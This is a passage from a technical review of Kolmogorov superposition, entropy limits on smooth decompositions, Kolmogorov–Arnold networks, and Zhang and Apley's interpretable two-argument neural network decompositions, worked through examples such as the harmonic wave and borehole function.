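Divide [0,1]^n into m^n equal cells. In each cell, place a smooth bump with a height proportional to 1/m^q, pointing either up or down. Narrowing a bump by a factor of m multiplies its q-th derivatives by m^q, and the small height cancels this, so all derivatives up to order q stay below a fixed bound. There are 2^(m^n) ways to choose the directions, and any two choices differ by about 1/m^q somewhere. If ε is about 1/m^q, we can therefore distinguish at least about

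2^((1/ε)^(n/q))

functions at resolution ε. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions is the ε-entropy of the class. For functions with bounded derivatives up to order q, it grows like (1/ε)^(n/q) and no faster.

In a superposition of K functions, each with n′ inputs and bounded derivatives up to order q′, a small change in one function changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The entropy of the set of all superpositions with the same layout is therefore at most K·(1/ε)^(n′/q′), up to constants. If n/q is larger than n′/q′, then for any fixed K and small enough ε, there are too few superpositions to approximate every n-input function with bounded derivatives up to order q to within ε.

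For continuously differentiable functions with n = 3 and n′ = 2, ignoring constants, a resolution of 0.01 gives an entropy of 10^6 for f and 10^4 for each function of two inputs. At 0.001, the entropies are 10^9 and 10^6. A hundred functions of two inputs would be enough at a resolution of 0.01, but a thousand would be needed at 0.001.

This comparison covers one layout and one bound on the derivatives. There are only countably many layouts and whole-number bounds, so the Baire category theorem shows that some single f cannot be represented with any of them, though it doesn't construct that f. Marchenkov (2013), in *Interpolation and Superpositions of Multivariate Continuous Functions*, obtains Vitushkin's results by a different method, interpolating functions with high accuracy at widely spaced points.

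An explicit example is harder to find. Ablayev and Ablayeva (2010), in *A Communication Approach to the Superposition Problem*, construct a function f of k inputs by placing an upward or downward bump in each of many tiny cubes. A Boolean function sets each bump's direction by using one part of the cube's address to select a bit from the other part. They prove that, for any s, f cannot be written as F(h1, ..., hs), where each h_i has fewer than k inputs and is as smooth as f in their sense, and F is Hölder continuous. (A function is Hölder continuous if changing its inputs by δ changes its value by at most a constant times δ^γ, for some γ > 0.) However, f itself is not Hölder continuous, so it isn't an explicit example of Vitushkin's theorem for differentiable functions.

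### A fixed list of smooth latent functions

Suppose we choose a finite list of latent functions in advance and fit only the outer functions g_i to each black box. Smoothness then prevents even mean approximation. Fridman (1972), in *A nowhere dense space of linear superpositions of functions of several variables*, takes any finite list of twice continuously differentiable maps Φ_i from the cube [0,1]^3 to the plane and considers all sums

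χ1(Φ1(x)) + ... + χn(Φn(x))

with continuous χ_i. These sums are nowhere dense in mean square. In other words, any function can be changed slightly, as measured by the mean square error, so that no such sum is close to the result.

The pair (x_j, h_i(rest)) is a map of this kind if h_i is twice continuously differentiable. Fridman's theorem therefore covers sums of two-argument terms g_i(x_j, h_i(rest)) with a fixed list of smooth latent functions h_i, no matter how long the list is or how rough the g_i are.

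For some continuous functions, such sums explain almost none of the variance. The sums form a linear space that isn't dense, so some non-zero function is uncorrelated with all of them. By taking a continuous function close enough to that one, we can make r² as small as we like for every choice of g_i.

We can see this directly with three independent, uniform inputs. Isolate x1 and use x2 and x3 as the latent functions. The function

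f = (x2 − 1/2)(x3 − 1/2)

averages to zero over x3 at fixed x1 and x2, and over x2 at fixed x1 and x3. It is therefore uncorrelated with every g1(x1, x2) + g2(x1, x3), and the best r² is zero. Adding x2 + x3 as a third latent function makes this f exact, because we can write the product as a combination of squares. But another function now has an r² of zero. To find it, we take a smooth bump in x2 and x3 that vanishes near the edge of the square and differentiate it three times, once along the level lines of each latent function. The same recipe works for any finite list of weighted sums.

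*Linear superposition of smooth functions* (Kaufman, 1974) gives a short proof, for more inputs, that sums over fixed smooth maps can't represent every continuous function. *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables* (Vitushkin, 1964) shows that linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer inputs can't even represent every analytic function.

Rough latent functions, such as those in Bar-Natan's second exercise and in Kolmogorov's exact sum, avoid the obstacle. Feng and Gartside report that Fridman made Kolmogorov's inner functions Lipschitz, so their steepness is bounded. They still can't all be twice continuously differentiable.

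### Smooth is not the same as gentle

Fridman's theorem doesn't apply if we can choose h separately for each f and each tolerance. In the cell construction for mean approximation, we can round off the corners of both the staircase and g so that they have derivatives of every order. One smooth two-argument term can therefore approximate any continuous f in the mean, but it gets steeper as the tolerance shrinks.

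A fixed bound on the steepness of g and h changes the answer, because pairs (g, h) within the bound can approximate f arbitrarily well only if f has the two-argument form exactly. If a sequence of such pairs approximates f with mean errors that shrink to zero, then by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem a subsequence converges uniformly to a pair with the same bound. This limiting pair has a mean error of zero, and since f and the limiting g and h are continuous, it equals f at every point.

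For x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3, each bound M therefore leaves a mean error that no pair can go below.

### Is Kolmogorov's theorem relevant to neural networks?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's sum looks like a neural network with two hidden layers. The first layer computes and adds up the inner functions, and the second applies the outer functions. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio replied in 1989 with *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, and Věra Kůrková answered in 1991 with *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*.

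Schmidt-Hieber reviews the reasons for the first verdict. Kolmogorov's proof gives little guidance on how to compute the functions. The inner functions are continuous but very rough, and the outer functions depend on f and can vary wildly even when f is smooth. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) made a similar objection in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. They noted that practitioners use a few specific activation functions and add units until the fit is good enough, whereas Kolmogorov's theorem fixes the number of units and requires a different, unknown outer function for each f. In their view, the theorem "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

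David Sprecher's version of the inner function shows how rough it can be. *Explicit construction of approximate Kolmogorov superpositions with C²-smoothness* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) states that changing this function's input by δ changes its output by at most a constant times δ^(ln 2/ln γ), where γ is at least 2d + 2. With three inputs (d = 3) and γ = 8, the exponent is 1/3, so changing an input by one millionth may change the output by about a hundredth.

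Kůrková proposed settling for an approximation of f, which allows ordinary network units to approximate both the inner and the outer functions. This answers the objection about roughness, but the network is large. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that Kůrková's construction uses dm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)^d in the second. The error is of order 1/m if f is Lipschitz. With three inputs (d = 3) and m = 10, the layers have 330 and 133,100 units, with about 44 million connections between them. Standard approximation methods need about m^d parameters, or 1,000 here, for the same order of error.

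Schmidt-Hieber's own construction closes this gap by using the base-three code with values in the Cantor set. Suppose that changing each input of f by at most δ changes f by at most a constant times δ^β, with β ≤ 1. The outer function g then satisfies a bound of the same kind with the exponent

α = β·log 2/(d·log 3)

With eight inputs and β = 1, α is only 0.08, so g is very rough. But we only need to approximate g on the Cantor set, whose fractal dimension is log 2/log 3 instead of 1. This lower dimension offsets the roughness, so approximating g takes about as many parameters as approximating f directly. A deep ReLU network can approximate the code and uses most of its layers to do so.

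This makes Kolmogorov's idea only as efficient as standard methods when β ≤ 1. If f is smoother, it loses efficiency, because g stays rough even when f is linear. The resources needed still grow like m^d.

*Deep networks and the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem* (Montanelli, 2019) describes a result that reduces the effect of dimension, but only when deep ReLU networks can efficiently approximate the outer functions. Schmidt-Hieber points out that the outer function depends on f in a complicated way, so it is hard to derive an explicit rate from the smoothness of f.

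The regularity of the outer functions remains an open problem. Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, imagine an adversary who distorts the values in the hidden layer with a continuous, invertible map before the network adds them up. We know the map and may choose a new outer function, but can't undo the distortion. They prove that one set of inner functions can withstand any countable list of such maps fixed in advance. For continuous families of maps, they can't rule out that the outer functions become steeper without limit. They consider this question relevant to whether the theorem can support a general theory of networks.

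### What universal approximation adds

Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function uniformly on any closed and bounded set. The activation function can be any squashing function, meaning one that never decreases and goes from 0 to 1. In 1993, Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that a continuous activation function makes this possible exactly when it isn't a polynomial, as Ismailov reports. Neither result limits the number of hidden units, and Hornik and colleagues say they don't address how many units a given accuracy requires.

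These theorems don't show that a good pair g and h exists for a given f. They show that if one exists, an IANN's two subnetworks can approximate both functions. Suppose f(x) = g(x_j, h(rest)), and let ĝ and ĥ be approximations with uniform errors ε_g and ε_h. We can split the total error into two parts:

f − ĝ(x_j, ĥ) = [g(x_j, h) − g(x_j, ĥ)] + [g(x_j, ĥ) − ĝ(x_j, ĥ)]

Let L be the largest steepness of g in its second argument. The first bracket is then at most Lε_h and the second at most ε_g, so

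total error ≤ ε_g + Lε_h

(ĝ has to be accurate over the whole range of ĥ, which may be slightly wider than that of h.)

For the harmonic wave with the amplitude isolated, g(x1, h) = x1 sin h and L = 2. To keep the error from h below 0.04, which is 1% of f's range, we need ε_h = 0.02. Since h runs from 0 to 5π, this is an accuracy of about one part in 800. For the grid code with eight inputs and five intervals per axis, g can change by as much as f's whole range between adjacent codes. There are 78,125 codes, so h may have to be accurate to about one part in eight million. The universal approximation theorems apply in both cases, but only the first function looks learnable by a network of moderate size.

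### What a nested chain can save

For a Lipschitz function of eight inputs, an error of 0.1 corresponds to m = 10, and standard methods need about 10^8 parameters, up to constants. Now suppose that f is a chain of seven Lipschitz functions of two inputs:

f(x) = g1(x1, g2(x2, ... g7(x7, x8)))

Each function needs about 100 parameters for an error of 0.1, so all seven need about 700. This kind of structure, where f is built from functions that each have few inputs, is usually called compositional sparsity.

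This count leaves out how errors build up along the chain. If every function has an error of ε and a steepness of at most L in its nested argument, applying the error bound repeatedly gives

total error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + ... + L⁶)

To keep the total error at 0.1, each function must have an error below 0.1. The table shows how many parameters are then enough, again up to constants.

| Function of eight inputs | Parameters for an error of 0.1 | Parameters for an error of 0.01 |
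|---|---|---|
| Chain with L = 1/2 | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| Chain with L = 1 | 34,000 | 3.4 million |
| Chain with L = 2 | 11 million | 1.1 billion |
| No known structure | 10^8 | 10^16 |

With L = 2, the chain reduces the requirement only ninefold at an error of 0.1. This slightly understates its advantage, because such a chain can be steeper than the Lipschitz function in the last row. But making the error ten times smaller multiplies the requirement by 100 for a chain and by 10^8 without structure, so the chain's advantage grows quickly.

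These exponents also appeared in the entropy count. Functions of n inputs with q bounded derivatives need about (1/ε)^(n/q) parameters, and the chain replaces n = 8 with n = 2. Extra smoothness reduces the number of parameters in both cases, so with two bounded derivatives, the simple counts for an error of 0.1 fall to about 10^4 without structure and 70 for the chain.

The saving depends on f. A smooth function of eight inputs can be exactly a chain only if it satisfies 21 differential equations. Adding layers to a network won't give f that structure if f lacks it.

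### Smooth sums with many terms

Exact sums can't be smooth for every smooth f, but approximate ones can. Song and colleagues construct sums of N terms of the form

g_q(λ1ψ_q(x1) + ... + λdψ_q(xd))

in which all the inner and outer functions are twice continuously differentiable. If f is Hölder continuous with exponent α, the uniform error is of order 1/N^α. Each term is nomographic, so this is also a smooth uniform approximation by N two-argument terms.

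The construction again uses overlapping grids, but the inner functions now rise everywhere instead of having flat steps. They are all shifted copies of one function. Their slopes are also gentle, staying below 2.4 in an illustration with N = 5.

For a Lipschitz f, ten terms give an error of order 1/10 whatever the number of inputs, but with eight inputs, describing the outer functions g_q still takes about 10^8 parameters. Each g_q has to take a suitable value for every cube of its grid, and with N = 10 there are about 10^8 cubes. The weighted sums map all these cubes into an interval of length 1, with weights as small as about 10^−7, so each g_q may have to change extremely quickly even though it is smooth.

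Song and colleagues show that an earlier, seemingly better result relies on a false assumption. Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh claimed that a network of splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials) could reach an error of order 1/N with about N^(3/2) parameters, regardless of d. Their count assumed that the derivatives stay below a bound independent of N, but the derivatives grow with powers of N in the narrow gaps between the cubes.

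### Rational functions

For some families of functions, we can write down a smooth decomposition directly. If f is a polynomial of degree k − 1 in x_j, a sum of k two-argument terms is enough, and interpolation at k points t1, ..., tk gives one:

f(x) = ℓ1(x_j)·f(t1, rest) + ... + ℓk(x_j)·f(tk, rest)

where ℓ_i is the polynomial of degree k − 1 that equals 1 at t_i and 0 at the other points. Each latent function is a slice of f, so an analyst can evaluate it by querying the black box with x_j fixed.

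Antoulas and colleagues extend this idea to rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. Their example with one variable is

H(s) = (s + 1)/(s² + s + 2)

At s = 1, 2 and 3, its values are 1/2, 3/8 and 2/7. To recover H from these values we need one weight for each point. We get the weight by multiplying the denominator of H at that point by a number that depends only on the points. The denominators are 4, 8 and 14 and the numbers are 1/2, −1 and 1/2, so the weights are 2, −8 and 7. Then

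H(s) = [1/(s − 1) − 3/(s − 2) + 2/(s − 3)] / [2/(s − 1) − 8/(s − 2) + 7/(s − 3)]

where each coefficient in the numerator is a weight times a value of H. Antoulas and colleagues use such formulas to separate the variables of a rational function of several inputs, so that only functions of one variable remain.

They describe this as decoupling without computation, but it requires knowing the denominator. If we have only the values of f, as with a black box, we first have to compute the weights from a matrix of difference quotients. For a function that isn't rational, the result is only an approximation.

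### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also build functions of many inputs from sums and functions of one input. Each connection in a KAN applies its own trainable function of one input, usually a spline, and each unit adds up the results. Unlike Kolmogorov's sum, a KAN can have any number of layers and units per layer.

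The rule for nested errors gives an error bound for KANs. Suppose f is exactly a KAN of fixed size whose functions of one input have four bounded derivatives. A cubic spline with G pieces approximates each function with an error of order 1/G⁴. The size of the network and the steepness of its functions are fixed, so the total error is also of order 1/G⁴. Doubling the number of pieces divides this bound by 16, however many inputs f has.

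The assumption that f has such a representation is strong. Kolmogorov's theorem gives an exact network for every continuous f, but the functions in that network aren't smooth enough for this bound. Song and colleagues note that representations of this kind guarantee only that a sufficiently large KAN can approximate f, and that the approximation rate is still open.

The entropy argument shows how much the assumption excludes. Addition is fixed and adds nothing to the entropy, so a KAN of fixed size whose functions have four bounded derivatives has entropy of order (1/ε)^(1/4). For functions of eight inputs with q bounded derivatives, the entropy grows like (1/ε)^(8/q), which is faster whenever q is less than 32. So some functions of eight inputs with 31 continuous derivatives do not exactly equal any finite KAN of this kind.

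A network can still approximate these functions uniformly if it is allowed to grow, but the resources needed depend on how fast it has to grow. Ismailov observes that the number of different functions in a KAN typically increases with the accuracy required.

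## How is the decomposition fitted to a black box, and how accurate is it?

Zhang and Apley build the two-argument form into the architecture of a neural network. The user chooses which input to isolate, and training then adjusts g and h together until their combination reproduces f.

### Training through a two-node bottleneck

The training data come from evaluating f. If f is a slow simulation, Zhang and Apley recommend fitting a surrogate first and treating it as f. They place the training points with a modified Latin hypercube design. A standard Latin hypercube divides each input's range into N equal intervals and puts exactly one of the N points in each interval, so the points cover the whole range of every input.

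The IANN then works in three steps:

- A fully connected subnetwork takes the d − 1 inputs other than x_j and returns one number, ĥ.
- The next layer has only two nodes. One holds ĥ, and the other holds a copy of x_j, which has bypassed the first subnetwork.
- A second fully connected subnetwork takes these two numbers and returns the prediction ĝ(x_j, ĥ).

Training minimises the average squared error over the N points:

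loss = (1/N) Σ (f − ĝ(x_j, ĥ))²

Afterwards the user plots ĝ over a grid of values of x_j and ĥ, and computes test r².

For the harmonic wave, x1 sin(2πx3/x2 + x4), test r² reaches 99.8% only when the amplitude x1 is the isolated input. It is relatively low when any of the other three inputs is isolated, and Zhang and Apley advise caution in interpreting those surfaces.

We can check the surface for the amplitude against ICE curves, which have no fitting error because they come directly from f. We compare each ICE curve with the slice ĝ(x1, ĥ) of the surface, where ĥ is computed once from the curve's fixed inputs. Zhang and Apley mark three such pairs of curves for the wave.

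### Choosing the input to isolate

Training one network for each input would show which choice works best, but Zhang and Apley avoid this with a calculation on f alone. It uses the fact that if f has the two-argument form, its gradient in the other inputs stays on one line as x_j varies. For each candidate x_j, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a sample of settings of the other inputs, and M evenly spaced values of x_j.
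2. At each setting, compute the gradient of f in the other inputs for every value of x_j. Call these vectors a_1, ..., a_M.
3. Find their main direction, the unit vector z for which Σ (z·a_m)² is largest.
4. Measure what is left over after projecting each gradient onto z:

E = Σ |a_m − (z·a_m)z|² / [(1/M) Σ |a_m|²]

The score E_j is the average of E over all settings, and the algorithm isolates the input with the smallest score. E's numerator is a sum and its denominator is an average, so E is M times the share of the squared gradient length that lies off the main direction. Using the same M for every input makes their scores comparable.

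For f = x1x2 + x3 on [0,1]^3, isolating x3 leaves nothing over. Isolating x1, with many values of x1, gives a leftover share of 4.9%, and by symmetry the same holds for x2. The algorithm therefore picks x3, the only input x_j for which f can be written exactly as g(x_j, h(the other inputs)).

The algorithm also selects an input to isolate when no choice is good. For x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3, the leftover share is 25% with x1 isolated and averages about 12% with x2 or x3 isolated, so the algorithm would choose x2 or x3. These choices are also better for uniform error, which can be as low as 1/4 with either of them isolated but no lower than 1/2 with x1 isolated.

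But the leftover share isn't an estimate of the approximation error, because it depends on the units of the inputs. For the wave with its phase isolated, at an amplitude of 1, a wavelength of 1 and a position of 0.5, the leftover share is only 2.0%, because the slope in the amplitude is small compared with the slopes in wavelength and position. Measuring the amplitude in a unit ten times as large makes its slope ten times as steep and raises the share to 33%. A share of zero stays zero in any units. Rescaling all inputs to [0,1] removes the choice of units, but the share still depends on the inputs' ranges.

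An input can also score low because it doesn't matter. Changing an input that has no effect on f leaves the gradient unchanged, so its score is zero and the algorithm may isolate it first. The first surface is then flat along that input's axis.

The algorithm needs derivatives of f, which rules out boosted trees and other models with jumps.

### Splitting h again

Splitting h until only functions of two inputs remain produces a chain of d − 1 surfaces. Zhang and Apley call this chain the original variable hierarchical (OVH) structure.

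The ordering algorithm chooses the inputs one at a time. For the second choice, it varies the first isolated input together with each new candidate and checks whether the gradient of f in the remaining inputs stays on one line. Once the wave's amplitude is isolated, the phase passes this check because the ratio of the slopes in wavelength and position is −x3/x2 whatever the amplitude and phase are. The wavelength and the position each fail it. So the order is amplitude, then phase, and the last surface shows wavelength and position together.

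Choosing greedily like this doesn't prevent a complete split if f is exactly nested in some order and its slopes are never zero. If x_j can be isolated first, fixing it in the nested formula leaves a nested formula in the other inputs, so the remaining function can still be split completely. This isn't guaranteed when f is only approximately nested.

One network fits all the levels at once. It has a chain of two-node bottlenecks, each holding one original input and the latent function from the level below. The training loss measures only the error in the final output. According to Zhang and Apley, estimating the levels together makes errors less likely to build up from one level to the next.

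The nested network reaches 99.95% on the wave, slightly more than the 99.8% of the network with one split. Both forms can represent the wave exactly, and the nested form is more restrictive, so the improvement must come from the architecture and the training.

A second example, with five inputs, shows how to use the chain:

f = (5x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 − 4.5)²

Here every input has a leftover of zero, so the order in which the algorithm isolates them (x1, x5, x4, then the pair x2 and x3) is arbitrary. Test r² is 99.97%. The surfaces also show where f is largest. The first surface peaks at two corners, one of which has x1 = 0 and h1 = 1.5. The second surface gives h1 = 1.5 at x5 = 0 and h2 = 2, the third gives h2 = 2 at x4 = 0 and h3 = −0.5, and the fourth gives h3 = −0.5 at x2 = x3 = 0. So f has a maximum where all five inputs are 0. Tracing the other corner the same way leads to the point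 where all five are 1. Both results agree with the formula.

### Grouping the inputs first

Nine inputs require eight surfaces, which is a lot to read. The DASH structure nests weighted sums of separate groups of inputs, so p groups need only p − 1 surfaces, plus a list of weights for each group.

Two inputs can share a weighted sum if the ratio of their slopes is the same number everywhere in the box. This condition is stricter than the one for isolating an input x_j, where the ratio may vary with everything except x_j. Grouping inputs this way adds only one layer to the front of the network, with one linear node per group.

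Zhang and Apley test the structure on a function of nine inputs:

f = [7 exp(−4v3²) + v2 − 1.5]·(v1 − 0.3)²

where

- v1 = x7 − 1.5x8 + 0.7x9
- v2 = 2x4 − 1.5x5 + 0.7x6
- v3 = 1.5x1 + x2 − 2x3

The algorithm finds the three groups without being given their number, and the fit reaches 99.98% with two surfaces instead of eight. The weights it learns for v1 are 0.667, −1.001 and 0.467, which are two thirds of the true weights. The network can't recover that factor because g can always undo it.

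The fitted surface is useful to a designer who controls six of the inputs but not x7, x8 and x9, which vary in a product's daily use. The designer wants f to change as little as possible with v1. On the fitted surface, f changes least with v1 where the latent function is about −1.0, and the second surface shows which designs produce that value. In the formula, f stops depending on v1 when the square bracket is zero. A value of about −1.0 on the fitted axis therefore corresponds to zero in the formula, and both identify the same designs.

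The algorithm finds no groups for the wave because no two of the wave's slopes have a constant ratio. Zhang and Apley recommend trying DASH first and using the OVH structure if DASH finds no useful groups or fits poorly.

### The borehole function

The most realistic example with a known formula is the borehole function, which gives the flow of water between two aquifers through a borehole. Researchers often use it to test surrogates. UQTestFuns' *Borehole Function* writes it as

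f = 2πTu(Hu − Hl) / [ln(r/rw)·(1 + 2L·Tu/(ln(r/rw)·rw²·Kw) + Tu/Tl)]

The eight inputs, with the standard ranges from Simon Fraser University's *Borehole Function*, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| rw | radius of the borehole (m) | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| r | radius of influence (m) | 100 to 50,000 |
| Tu | transmissivity of the upper aquifer (m²/year) | 63,070 to 115,600 |
| Hu | potentiometric head of the upper aquifer (m) | 990 to 1,110 |
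| Tl | transmissivity of the lower aquifer (m²/year) | 63.1 to 116 |
| Hl | potentiometric head of the lower aquifer (m) | 700 to 820 |
| L | length of the borehole (m) | 1,120 to 1,680 |
| Kw | hydraulic conductivity of the borehole (m/year) | 9,855 to 12,045 |

Zhang and Apley number the inputs x1 to x8, but their list of ranges doesn't match their formula. In the formula, x1 is the transmissivity Tu and x3 is the radius rw, but the list has them swapped. With the listed ranges, x2 is at most 50,000 and x3 is at least 63,070, so the logarithm of x2/x3 is always negative, and so is the flow.

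With the DASH structure, the fit reaches a test r² of 99.99%, using 34,000 training points and a million test points. Finding the groups and their order took 96 seconds, and training took 245. The first group is {Hu, Hl}, with weights of −1.225 and 1.225, so the heads matter only through their difference. The second group contains Tu, r, rw and Tl, but its weights are 0, −0.002, 1.048 and 0.003, so it is in effect the borehole radius alone. L and Kw each form their own group, so three surfaces cover all eight inputs.

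An r² of 99.99% means a typical error of about 1% of the standard deviation of f, or about half a cubic metre a year for flows that range from about 8 to 310.

However, this function is easy to approximate. A plain linear model already reaches 94.68%, as Zhang and Apley report. The formula shows why the two-argument form does so well. Over the standard ranges, the term with L in the denominator is at least 40 times as large as the rest, so to within about 2.5%

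f ≈ π·rw²·Kw·(Hu − Hl)/L

Any factor in a product like this can be isolated exactly. Zhang and Apley also forced each of the eight inputs in turn into the first group, as a user interested in that input might, and test r² stayed between 99.94% and 99.99%.

Their total sensitivity indices are harder to explain. Each index measures how much of the variance involves a given input, alone or through interactions. Their index for x3, the borehole's radius, is 0.174, less than the 0.26 for each of the two heads. The product formula gives about 0.87 for the radius and 0.05 for each head if all inputs are uniform on the standard ranges. UQpyLab's *Sensitivity* reports 0.69 for the radius and 0.10 for each head, using a narrower, normal distribution for the radius.

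The published sensitivity indices would match a radius that varies over only about a sixth of its standard range. But the linear model's r² agrees with the full range, for which the product formula predicts 94.6%. So the fit probably used the right function and ranges, and the mistakes are in the list and the indices.

| Function | Inputs | Structure | Surfaces | Test r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic wave | 4 | one split, amplitude isolated | 1 | 99.8% |
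| Harmonic wave | 4 | OVH | 3 | 99.95% |
| Squared sum | 5 | OVH | 4 | 99.97% |
| Product of weighted sums | 9 | DASH | 2 | 99.98% |
| Borehole | 8 | DASH | 3 | 99.99% |

Every function in the table either has the fitted form exactly or comes within a few per cent of it, so these scores show that training can find a good pair when one exists, but not how often one exists for the black boxes that engineers use. Zhang and Apley also apply the method to a surrogate for a simulation of the potential energy of a material sample under strain, which is closer to the intended use.

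### Testing for structure before fitting

The two-argument form always isolates a single input, which excludes some simple functions. For example, x1x2 + x3x4 doesn't have the form whichever input is isolated. With x1 isolated, the gradient in the other inputs is (x1, x4, x3), which changes direction as x1 varies, and the other three cases follow by symmetry. But the function is a sum of two latent functions, x1x2 and x3x4, so one surface can show it exactly. Zhang and Apley suggest extending the IANN to trees in which each surface may have a latent function on both axes. They expect that something like their ordering algorithm could find the groups.

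A very similar test already existed. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, look for formulas that fit a table of data, a task known as symbolic regression. Trying every formula takes too long when there are many inputs, so they first break the problem into parts. One of the structures that they look for is

f(x) = g[h(some inputs), the other inputs]

which they call generalized symmetry. If h takes all the inputs but one, this is the two-argument form.

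The method trains a smooth neural network on the data and computes the network's gradient with respect to the inputs in a candidate group, while the inputs outside the group take values from other data points. It scales each gradient to length 1. The score is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the average of v·vᵀ, where v is a scaled gradient. (The paper's text has "smallest eigenvalue", but its formula requires the largest.) The group with the lowest median score is the best candidate.

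Scaling the gradients keeps the places where f is steep from dominating the score, but it also gives gradients close to zero as much weight as large ones, even though their directions are the hardest to estimate. For the wave with its phase isolated, the leftover is 12% with scaled gradients, compared with 2.0% for Zhang and Apley's method at the same setting.

Udrescu and colleagues also check candidates without derivatives. Once they have a formula for h, they start from a data point, change the inputs to h without changing h's value or the other inputs, and see whether the output changes. This tests directly whether f depends on h's inputs only through h.

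To save time, they test only groups of up to three inputs, and so they tend to find nested structure from the inside out. One of their test equations adds four velocities according to special relativity. The algorithm first discovers that two of them matter only through

(v1 + v2)/(1 + v1v2)

with speeds measured in units of the speed of light. It replaces the pair with this single number, finds the same pattern again with the third velocity, and solves the remaining equation in two inputs by brute force. An IANN would peel off one velocity at a time from the outside. The result here is a formula instead of a set of surfaces, so h has an exact meaning.

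The method found the correct formula for all twelve new equations with modular structure, each within two hours. The earlier version of AI Feynman, which recognised fewer kinds of structure, solved five of them. Some other equations remained unsolved because structure tests can't help with a complicated function of one input.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) turns such tests into a tool that draws a tree of the structure of any trained network. It distinguishes three cases, each more general than the one before:

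- Separability means that f is a sum or a product of functions of separate groups. For a sum, the mixed second derivatives between the groups are zero. For a product, the same holds for log|f|.
- Generalized separability means that f = F(g + h), with g and h depending on separate groups. The ratio of a slope in one group to a slope in the other is then a product of a function of each group.
- Generalized symmetry is the structure that Udrescu and colleagues test for.

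For (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², both a KAN and an ordinary network gave the correct tree at the end of training. For sin(x1)/√(x2² + x3²), the test classified both networks partway through training as products of three functions of one input, which is more structure than the function has. The correct tree appeared only when the fit improved. Udrescu and colleagues argue that overfitting to noise usually hides structure and doesn't create it, but a network that hasn't yet fitted the data well can evidently show structure that the function lacks.

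The results can also depend on the random seed and on the threshold for calling a derivative zero. More basically, a model can fit the values of f well without fitting its derivatives well. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of adding ε·sin(x/ε) to a function. With ε = 0.001, the values change by at most 0.001, but the second derivative changes by up to 1,000. The slope changes by up to 1, however small ε is, so the ordering algorithm for the IANN has the same weakness when f is a surrogate.

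Function values alone are enough to test separability. *KAN-SR* (2025) uses tests from the first AI Feynman before fitting small KANs. It splits the inputs into two groups and evaluates an interpolating network with one group fixed at its mean, then the other, then both. If f is a sum over the two groups, adding the first two values and subtracting the third gives f exactly. The method divides the mismatch by the network's validation error and accepts the split if the ratio is below 10. The threshold of 10 is a judgement call, but the scaling makes sense because the test can't be more accurate than the network.

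### Adding instead of nesting

Zhang and Apley compare the IANN with neural additive models, which train a separate subnetwork for each input and add up the outputs. Like any additive model, these can't represent interactions, and how much accuracy they lose as a result depends on the function. With independent, uniform inputs, the best possible additive model explains less than a quarter of the variance of the four-input harmonic wave. For the borehole function, the best additive model explains about 96%.

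*DualFlexKAN* (2026), a newer KAN variant, also lets the user inspect the learned curves. Trained on exp(−x²) + 0.5 sin(3x), it produced internal curves that resemble bell shapes and sine waves, and their sum closely matches the target. This is encouraging for reading individual curves, but the target has only one input, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can separate the effects of several inputs.

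The explainable networks of Vaughan and colleagues are more flexible, because an input may appear in several of their weighted sums. They can exactly represent a function for which every IANN is wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere:

x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 = x3 + ¼(x1 + x2 − x3)² − ¼(x1 − x2 + x3)²

One straight line and two parabolas are enough. But x1 appears in both parabolas, one added and the other subtracted, and neither alone shows that f is linear in x1. Zhang and Apley considered allowing overlapping sums in the DASH structure but decided against it because they don't yet know how to keep the effect of a single input readable when it appears in more than one sum.

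## What can be inferred from a fitted decomposition?

Some features of a fitted pair g and h are facts about f, and others are choices that the training happened to make. To tell them apart, take

f = x1x2x3

on [1,2]^3 and isolate x1. One exact pair is h = x2x3 with g(x1, h) = x1·h. Another is h = log x2 + log x3 with g(x1, h) = x1·e^h. Both pairs have a test r² of 100%.

With h = x2x3, the surface g is linear in h. In the second plot, which shows h over x2 and x3, the slope in x2 equals x3, so the two inputs appear to interact. With h = log x2 + log x3, g rises exponentially in h, and all cuts through the second plot along x2 have the same shape and differ only in height. Both fits are perfect, but an analyst who uses the second plot to check whether x2 and x3 interact would conclude that they do from the first fit and that they don't from the second.

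In f itself, x2 and x3 interact, because raising x2 by 0.1 raises f by 0.1·x1x3, which depends on x3. To see this from the plots, the analyst has to follow the change in x2 through both surfaces. The plots can also show an interaction that f doesn't have. For f = x1 + x2 + x3, choosing h = e^(x2 + x3) produces one in the second plot.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Let φ be any continuous, strictly monotone function on the range of h. Replacing h by φ(h), and g(x_j, u) by g(x_j, φ⁻¹(u)), leaves f unchanged. The training loss depends only on the network's output, so it can't determine the scale of h. Zhang and Apley mention only the case where φ adds or multiplies by a constant, and say that this doesn't affect the interpretation. They are right about constants, but a logarithm does affect it. A full chain for d inputs has d − 2 latent functions, and each can be rescaled separately.

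| Survives rescaling of h | Depends on the scale of h |
|---|---|
| The level sets of h | The values on the h axis and the distances between them |
| The curve in x_j at a given setting of the other inputs | Whether g is linear, curved or steep in h |
| Whether x_j interacts with the other inputs | Whether the other inputs interact inside h |
| The ratio of the slopes of h in two inputs | The size and sign of each slope |
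| How often g switches between rising and falling along h | The direction in which h increases |

For the product, the slope in x2 divided by the slope in x3 is x3/x2. At x2 = 1 and x3 = 2 this ratio is 2, so a small rise in x2 has the same effect on f as a rise twice as large in x3. This holds for every x1 and however h is scaled.

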